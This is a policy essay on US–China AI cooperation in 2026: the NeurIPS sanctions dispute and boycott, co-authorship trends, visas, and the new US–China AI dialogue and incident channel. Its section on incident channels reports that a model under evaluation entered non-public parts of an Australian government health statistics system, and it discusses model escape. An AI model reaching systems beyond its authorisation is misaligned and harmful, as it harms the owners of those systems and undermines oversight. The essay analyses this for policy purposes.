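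The answer changes if the author works for Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company. The Treasury put it on the SDN list in January 2025 for its alleged role in hacking American networks. NeurIPS may not take the company's sponsorship or registration fees, or pay it prize money. Americans can read a paper its staff have posted online, and could probably reprint it. It is unclear whether volunteers could review the paper first, and NeurIPS avoids the question by refusing submissions from SDN-listed organisations. This seems sensible for a non-profit, since the Treasury can fine people who break sanctions by accident. The conference probably loses little by it, because few of the 873 entities are likely to do much AI research.

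A doctoral student at Harbin Institute of Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2020, may submit a conference paper and attend. An American co-author may send the student drafts and research code if they intend to publish them. But the listing can restrict access to equipment and commercial software. In 2020 the American company MathWorks cut off the university's access to MATLAB, a program that engineers use for calculations. The student may also have trouble getting a visa. A US proclamation of May 2020 bars many graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that Washington links to the military. It applies to study and research visas, not short conference visits, but a consular officer may still ask about the same ties.

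### IEEE and Huawei in 2019

Organisers had been overcautious before. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and later that month IEEE told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. Its concern was understandable, because reviewers read unpublished manuscripts and IEEE might have been passing American research to Huawei. Huawei employees could still submit papers.

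The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main Chinese society for computer scientists, suspended its cooperation with one of IEEE's societies, and a Peking University professor resigned from IEEE editorial boards. On 2 June, a few days after news of the restriction spread, IEEE lifted it, saying the Commerce Department had clarified that Huawei employees could review and edit papers. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* attributes the reversal to opposition from Chinese academics. That opposition probably made IEEE act faster, but the department's clarification made it safe to lift the restriction.

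### Four days in March 2026

In its handbook for authors, released on 23 March, the NeurIPS foundation said US law barred it from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. It said it was therefore "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". Caixin reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

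The handbook linked to a Treasury search tool that covers the SDN list and several milder lists. An author who searched for Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC or the AI company Megvii would get a match, although the sanctions on those companies only bar Americans from trading their securities. Harbin Institute of Technology is on a Commerce Department list that the tool doesn't cover. But the handbook also mentioned "trade restrictions" without saying which, so the university's researchers couldn't be sure they were unaffected. The lists are easy to confuse. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article wrongly puts Huawei and SMIC on the SDN list.

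On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF) called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal. On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchanges, as Tang reported.

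Baptista reported for Reuters that on 27 March CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS, and said it would support travel to domestic conferences or to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics' rights. CAST also said it would no longer recognise papers accepted by NeurIPS this year. Losing that recognition could hurt a young researcher more than losing travel funding, because recognised papers help Chinese academics win grants and promotion.

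Some researchers outside these societies also objected. Caixin names two Tencent researchers who turned down senior roles at the conference, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, also refused to review, although The Transmitter notes that she was not a citizen of a sanctioned country or employed by a listed institution.

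NeurIPS backed down hours after CAST's announcement. "The responsibility for that error is ours as an organization," NeurIPS (2026) wrote in an apology that was still on its home page at the end of November. NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication with its legal team. The new text limited the ban to the SDN list and allowed institutions on the milder lists to submit.

*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* credits Chinese researchers with considerable leverage. In 2025, NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers and 1,600 area chairs, who supervise reviewers, and it would have struggled to replace many of them before the May submission deadline. The foundation may still have made an honest mistake, as it says. The boycott gave it a reason to correct the mistake quickly, and it could do so because the law had never required the wider ban. If Huawei had been on the SDN list, a boycott alone could not have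 got its papers accepted.

The correction gave authors clear instructions only briefly. By 6 April, the eligibility section of the NeurIPS handbook had shrunk to a single line referring authors to State Department guidelines, and the latest version has the same line. But the Treasury runs the SDN list, so an author unsure about an employer now has less guidance than in late March.

### After the apology

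In April, CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assessed scientists, The Wire China reported. A Chinese scientist who had been an area chair said many of his peers had decided not to submit because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Neither CAST nor CCF has shown any sign since then of changing its position.

CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. A serious rival to NeurIPS would be the kind of substitute that Farrell and Newman's theory predicts, but it would take years to build. Researchers want to publish where the best people in their field will read their work, and CAST can't arrange that by paying for travel.

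The apology also left unresolved the question of who governs the conference. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no member of the foundation's 2025 board was affiliated with a mainland Chinese institution. The paper describes the 2026 settlement as more fragile than the 2019 one, because IEEE had an answer from the government whereas NeurIPS relied on its own reading of the law. A new board or a more cautious lawyer could interpret the law differently.

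NeurIPS still grew this year, to 7,896 main-track papers and about 35,000 attendees, according to Sokolov and Kogan (2026) in *NeurIPS 2026*. Last year it accepted 5,290 papers and drew about 25,000 people, KrASIA reported. Neither of this year's figures is broken down by country, and with almost 50 per cent more papers, the conference could have lost many Chinese authors without shrinking.

Some prominent researchers from China are taking part. Liu Tie-Yan, the head of a research institute in Beijing, gives the first invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 Spans Three Continents for the First Time* (2026) calls him the first scholar employed by a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. These examples are weak evidence about ordinary authors, because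 a famous scientist doesn't need a NeurIPS paper for promotion and NeurIPS had an obvious reason to invite a speaker from Beijing this year.

Submissions to another conference give a reason to doubt that the boycott had a large effect. Chinese academics submitted more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting of IJCAI, an older general AI conference, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 in Review* (2026). That was over 60 per cent of the total, even though CCF had recently downgraded IJCAI from its A list to its B list, which should have made it less attractive to them. The comparison is imperfect because a B-list paper still counts for something in China, while CAST has said that a NeurIPS paper will count for nothing. Counting the affiliations on this year's NeurIPS papers would give a better answer.

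### How often Americans and Chinese write together

Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined every paper accepted at last year's NeurIPS and found that American and Chinese institutions accounted for a substantial part of the authorships. By their group's analysis, China overtook the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. The two countries were also close in April at ICLR, another leading conference. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions had about 40 per cent of author affiliations on poster papers and 30 per cent on papers selected for talks, while American institutions had roughly 30 per cent and 40 per cent. ICLR had chosen those papers before the NeurIPS dispute began.

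These figures show that researchers from both countries still publish in the same places, but not whether they work together. Measuring that requires counting papers with authors from both countries.

| Count | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marina Zhang, University of Technology Sydney | 1.4 million publications from 25 years in the Web of Science, an index of academic literature | US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 |
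| WIRED, NeurIPS 2024 | Affiliations on 4,497 papers | 134 joint papers, or 3.0 per cent |
| WIRED, NeurIPS 2025 | Affiliations on 5,290 papers | 141 joint papers, or 2.7 per cent |

Zhang told The Wire China that research networks were forming two clusters, one centred on China and the other on the United States. Her data cover a long period, but they come from the Web of Science, which covers journals better than conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their best work. The technology magazine WIRED examined a relevant conference, but only two years of it, and the AI coding tool it used for the analysis may have misread some affiliations. Judging by its numbers, joint work seems to have been rare and fairly stable before the dispute, with no sign of a sudden collapse.

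The peak in 2019 counts against the idea that separate technology drives researchers apart, because the first broad American controls on AI chips came three years later. Before those controls, the US Justice Department had begun the China Initiative in 2018, a campaign against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage, and the pandemic had stopped most travel from early 2020. Mengye Ren of New York University, who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people now worry about whether to give even a single talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". Clearer export rules would only partly help such people, because they fear being investigated.

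Counts by affiliation also miss personal ties between the two countries. A researcher from Shanghai who works at Stanford counts as American, even if she talks to her former classmates every week. The Carnegie Endowment followed up on a sample of 675 leading researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of the 100 who came from China and worked at American institutions, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Their personal contacts are probably more useful to a joint safety project than a few extra co-authored papers, but an investigation or a visa rule would affect these researchers first.

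### Visas and host cities

Critics of NeurIPS proposed holding the conference outside the United States and moving the foundation that runs it abroad. Meeting elsewhere would help with visas but not with sanctions, which apply to the foundation wherever it meets. Moving the foundation would help with sanctions, though perhaps less than its supporters hope, because American reviewers and staff would still have to obey US law. The foundation behind RISC-V, the open chip design, made a similar move in 2020, when it transferred its legal home to Switzerland after members worried about American trade restrictions.

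Conferences outside the United States can also have visa problems. When IJCAI met in Bremen, Germany, in August, 669 people had registered from China, two more than from Germany, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said this was largely because some visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. The organisers are considering changes to the programme to help Chinese participants attend next year's meeting in Kyoto.

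Leiphone contrasts China's 60 per cent share of submissions with its smaller attendance, but visas explain only part of the difference. IJCAI accepted 541 Chinese papers, about 13 per cent of those submitted, and there were 669 Chinese registrations, more than one for each accepted paper. The loss came from people who registered but did not arrive, and nobody has published a count of them.

NeurIPS has three sites, which gives authors some choice of which country's visa to apply for. It guarantees one place per accepted paper, for an author named in advance, who states a preferred city. If a site fills up, NeurIPS says it allocates places by a randomised process that considers necessity and preference. The guarantee holds only for the assigned city. A student from Harbin who asked for Sydney and got Atlanta might therefore be unable to use the guaranteed place, unless the organisers treated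 visa trouble as a necessity.

Holding a conference at several sites may also keep people apart. A Chinese student at an American university may choose Atlanta over Sydney because she fears she won't be let back into the United States. Her former classmates in Beijing will find Sydney easier to attend. They then all attend NeurIPS without meeting. This is still much better than excluding any of them, but attendance figures for the whole conference will overstate how much contact it produces.

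### The exemption for standards

Standards bodies had similar trouble in 2019 and got a clearer answer. Soon after Huawei went on the Entity List, the Wi-Fi Alliance restricted its participation, and the SD Association, which sets the standard for memory cards, removed Huawei from its member list. Both restored the company within days. American companies still worried that an engineer who explained a technical proposal to a committee with Huawei staff on it might be exporting technology to Huawei.

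After the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, some American companies kept quiet in standards meetings or stayed away. Huawei's engineers went on making proposals, so the listing weakened the American side in the meetings where companies were settling the rules for 5G. In June 2020 the department issued a rule to correct this. It allowed American companies to release technology to Huawei without a licence if they did so to help develop or revise a standard in a recognised standards organisation. The rule applied only to less sensitive technology and did not cover business deals discussed on the sidelines.

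In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to everyone on the Entity List and to some software, and in 2024 it widened its definition of standards work. An American engineer can now discuss a draft standard with someone from Harbin Institute of Technology or the model developer Zhipu on much the same terms as with someone from Huawei. The exemption doesn't cover anyone on the SDN list.

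Washington made this exception because American companies were losing influence, and they seem unlikely to lobby as hard for authors at SDN-listed organisations. But conferences need less help. The exclusion for published research already covers most of what their participants do, and the Treasury could remove much of the remaining doubt with a page of guidance on peer review. It could also tell organisers that they don't have to turn away institutions on its less restrictive lists.

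Standards committees have their own limits as places to discuss safety. The main international committee on AI, which ISO and IEC run jointly, has an American secretariat and held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018, so it is as shared as any forum in the field. But it works slowly, and its best-known standard, published in December 2023, covers how organisations should manage their use of AI but doesn't specify how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

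Researchers who wanted to compare safety tests on Kimi K3 and Beam would therefore probably do better to plan a joint paper. If they intended from the start to publish their methods and results, the export rules would let them exchange drafts and code, even if one of them worked at a listed university. They would have to leave out any test questions too dangerous to print. CAST's refusal to recognise NeurIPS papers would give the Chinese authors a reason to submit the work to another conference.

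## Whether direct US–China talks can replace wider meetings

Researchers can find a lawful way to exchange drafts of a joint paper, but they need officials to arrange for a foreign government to respond when a model breaks out of a test. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication line for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. If these direct talks could also do the technical work of shared forums, it would matter less whether summits and conferences split.

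### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. No second round followed. In Lima that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, the first time their countries had said so together. Biden left office two months later, and the talks stopped until Donald Trump went to Beijing.

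### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Xi from 13 to 15 May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries with its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The presidents agreed to launch government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw only "uncertain promise" in the channels the visit produced. In July, Chow reported that the governments had still announced few details.

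On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Greer said the talks had left out export controls on chips, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

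At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a deal to set up an AI safety channel. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They have not explained which line an official should use if an AI agent attacks a military network and nobody yet knows who sent it.

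### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word except in the places below.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
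| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government did not use it in its own text, and neither did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026), its announcement of the deal.

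The difference between "superintelligence" and "AI" matters because it affects which incidents count. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at almost everything, so an official who read the American text in that sense could decide that no incident had ever qualified. "AI" is too broad, since it also covers a delivery robot that hits a cyclist. The governments could avoid both problems by listing the kinds of incident they mean in both languages and letting politicians choose what to call the technology.

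Washington and Beijing also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, by contrast wanted the talks to help more countries make themselves heard, in a commentary that appears in Wallstreetcn's *What Will the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss in November?*. For Washington, the talks are partly an alternative to wider meetings, while Beijing would like them to lead back to those meetings.

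The same commentary proposed that the two sides first agree on how to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one. Bessent described a different agenda in a 10 November speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement "firmly in command", and said they would have a direct channel for serious incidents.

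The incident channel is the only item on both the US and Chinese lists. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention Bessent's other subjects. The lists don't conflict, because evaluators who compare how they test models would find it easier to agree on what a serious failure looks like.

### Shenzhen and the November exchange

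Trump and Xi met for the third time this year on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they still agreed to establish some safeguards. This is consistent with Trump's warning, since he can accept a limit that binds only China and the United States while rejecting rules written by everyone. But BigGo Finance mostly gathers other outlets' news, and what the "minimum guardrails" are is unclear.

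Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be a change from February, when both governments declined to endorse the A Coruña principles on military AI.

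However, Bessent was describing the deal in a television interview, and he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" ones. A drone that picks its own target might violate a commitment covering any decision but comply with one covering only major decisions. A soldier could also be "involved" without being in control, for example by approving a list of targets in a few seconds. An agreed text would settle what the presidents had promised, but it would not show whether their armed forces were complying.

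It is less clear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 8 October, China's foreign ministry declined to give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred the reporter to an unnamed department, Wallstreetcn reported. On 17 November, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date. A week later, Caixin still described the dialogue as planned for November.

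By early December there was no public sign of a separate session between the two sides. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If the conversation was the exchange, it can hardly have included much comparison of testing methods. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, as well as unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls.

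### What an incident channel needs

The usual model for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It connected two teleprinters, and operators at both ends sent test messages every hour. In 1971, the two governments agreed when to use their communications for nuclear accidents, and each promised to tell the other immediately about an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion.

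A communication line can exist before anyone has written rules for it, so critics are a little unfair if they expect the US–China channel to have a complete procedure after ten weeks. But the two governments lack a shared understanding of what an AI incident is, whereas officers know what a nuclear explosion is. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no common criteria for giving notice or common idea of how to respond, so one might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

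A working channel needs a threshold for sending a warning, people on call to send and receive it, a way to verify it, and an agreed response. An incident that OpenAI disclosed this year is a useful test of all four. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which covers Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients or clients, according to EconoTimes.

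The incident seems minor judged by the damage it caused, and the US government might reasonably have decided that it was not a national security event. The model's behaviour makes it look more serious, because a system under test had entered a foreign government's computers. Yuyuan Tantian wanted governments to report cases in which a model escapes or gets out of control, and this might well have been one.

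A threshold based on behaviour would give earlier warning but could produce so many reports that officials stopped reading them. One based on damage would produce fewer reports, but some would arrive too late. The governments could combine the two by sending urgent warnings about serious harm and a monthly summary of the rest. They have not said which approach they prefer.

A warning about the Medicare incident would have had to start with OpenAI, whose staff were best placed to know what the model had been doing. It is unclear whom they should have called. The Treasury negotiated the channel but does not test AI models. CAISI, the government's testing institute, has the expertise, but the White House has not said that CAISI will run the channel. China has not publicly named an office to receive the call either.

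Staffing the hotline would not guarantee that calls were answered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. An AI hotline might be more reliable if technical staff used it every week for routine matters, because answering would then have no political meaning.

Beijing would also have wanted to check the report, particularly the claim that the model had acted without orders. OpenAI's record of the model's actions and reasoning would have been the best evidence, but sharing it might have revealed how the model breaks into computers. Chinese officials would be just as wary of disclosing their own failures. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in Beijing, has suggested that dialogue could help Washington exploit China's vulnerabilities.

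The side sending a warning could limit what it reveals by giving only the time of the intrusion, the network addresses that the model used and the systems it touched. The owner of those systems could compare these details with its own records. In the Medicare case, however, the owner was the Australian government, which is not part of the US–China channel, so China would have received a report that only Australia could check.

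The response is also undefined. OpenAI could have stopped the model, kept its records and promised a fuller account within a few days. A receiving government could acknowledge the warning, look for similar activity on its own networks and hold off on retaliating while it investigated. If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's system, that pause would probably have been the most valuable part of the arrangement, but neither public text currently provides for one.

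The arrangement fits open-weight models even less well. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models, which works only if someone in the country can see what the model is doing. When a hacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks this autumn, DeepSeek and the Chinese government may not have known. The South Koreans were most likely to notice first, but they aren't part of the US–China channel.

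### What the two governments do well

Direct talks can produce high-level agreements quickly. The two governments took five days to turn Bessent's proposal into a public agreement, while the UN's scientific panel on AI took almost a year to go from its founding resolution to its first report. But a quick agreement does not guarantee that specialists will work quickly. More than six months after the presidents agreed in Beijing to start talks, there is no public evidence that specialists from the two countries have compared any tests.

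The talks also bring together the two countries with the most advanced models, represented by officials who can commit their governments. WAICO does not include the United States, the network of government AI institutes does not include China, and Washington sent only working-level officials to the UN dialogue in July. A Treasury secretary and a vice-premier can authorise steps that scientists cannot, such as letting government evaluators exchange methods.

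The strongest argument for the direct talks is that they continued while the technology dispute got worse. The US government threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 in July and made its alert proposal in September. It filed its rule on rented computing on 16 November, and the presidents met three days later. If separate technology always produced separate forums, one would expect the talks to have broken down during these months.

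Keeping export controls off the agenda probably helped, because neither side had to win that argument before discussing incidents. Washington also postponed some of its harshest measures, partly to protect relations with Beijing, so the talks haven't had to withstand them. American policy combines cooperation with competition. In the interview in which Bessent praised the agreement on military AI, he also said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

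According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks this kind of rivalry makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Her objection does not rule out an aim as modest as an alert line. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives, and officials can form that habit without agreeing on much.

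### What is missing from the room

The known participants in the September talks were finance and trade officials. Working-level teams continued the meetings the next day and may have included technical experts, but neither government has named any. Trade negotiators can agree that both countries should test models before release, but they can't compare the results themselves.

This would be fairly easy to fix. The United States could send evaluators from CAISI, and China could send people from CAICT, the government research academy. They could start with the public evaluation guide from the network of government institutes, which they could discuss without revealing anything. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue's next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. That is close to Bessent's agenda, so it might suit both governments.

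The dependence on Trump and Xi is harder to fix. The Geneva talks ended after one round, and the present talks owe much to the two leaders getting on well. Trump has also been ambivalent about the subject. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A dispute over another issue could also end the talks. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on arms control over US arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue is also part of the trade consultations, so an argument about tariffs or soybeans could delay a discussion about runaway agents.

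A scientific conference or a standards committee can still meet after losing one government's support, because it has its own staff, members and calendar. The US–China AI dialogue would be more durable if each country gave it a permanent office and the two agreed on a fixed schedule that did not depend on a presidential visit.

The largest omission in direct US–China talks is other countries. The Medicare incident and the South Korean bank attacks each involved a model from one of the two powers and a victim in a third country. Washington and Beijing could promise to pass relevant warnings to the affected country, but that country would have to trust them to do so promptly. In September OpenAI proposed a broader system of secure communication channels among governments worldwide and the operators of critical infrastructure, ABC News reported. Such a system would take longer to negotiate but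 would include the people whose computers a model had entered.

The direct talks also rely on wider meetings in a more practical way, because the leaders meet there. Biden and Xi agreed to the Geneva talks during the week of an APEC summit in California, and they made their nuclear statement during another in Peru. Trump went to Shenzhen for APEC this year, and he and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments stopped attending large meetings, their leaders would lose several of the occasions on which they have talked about AI.
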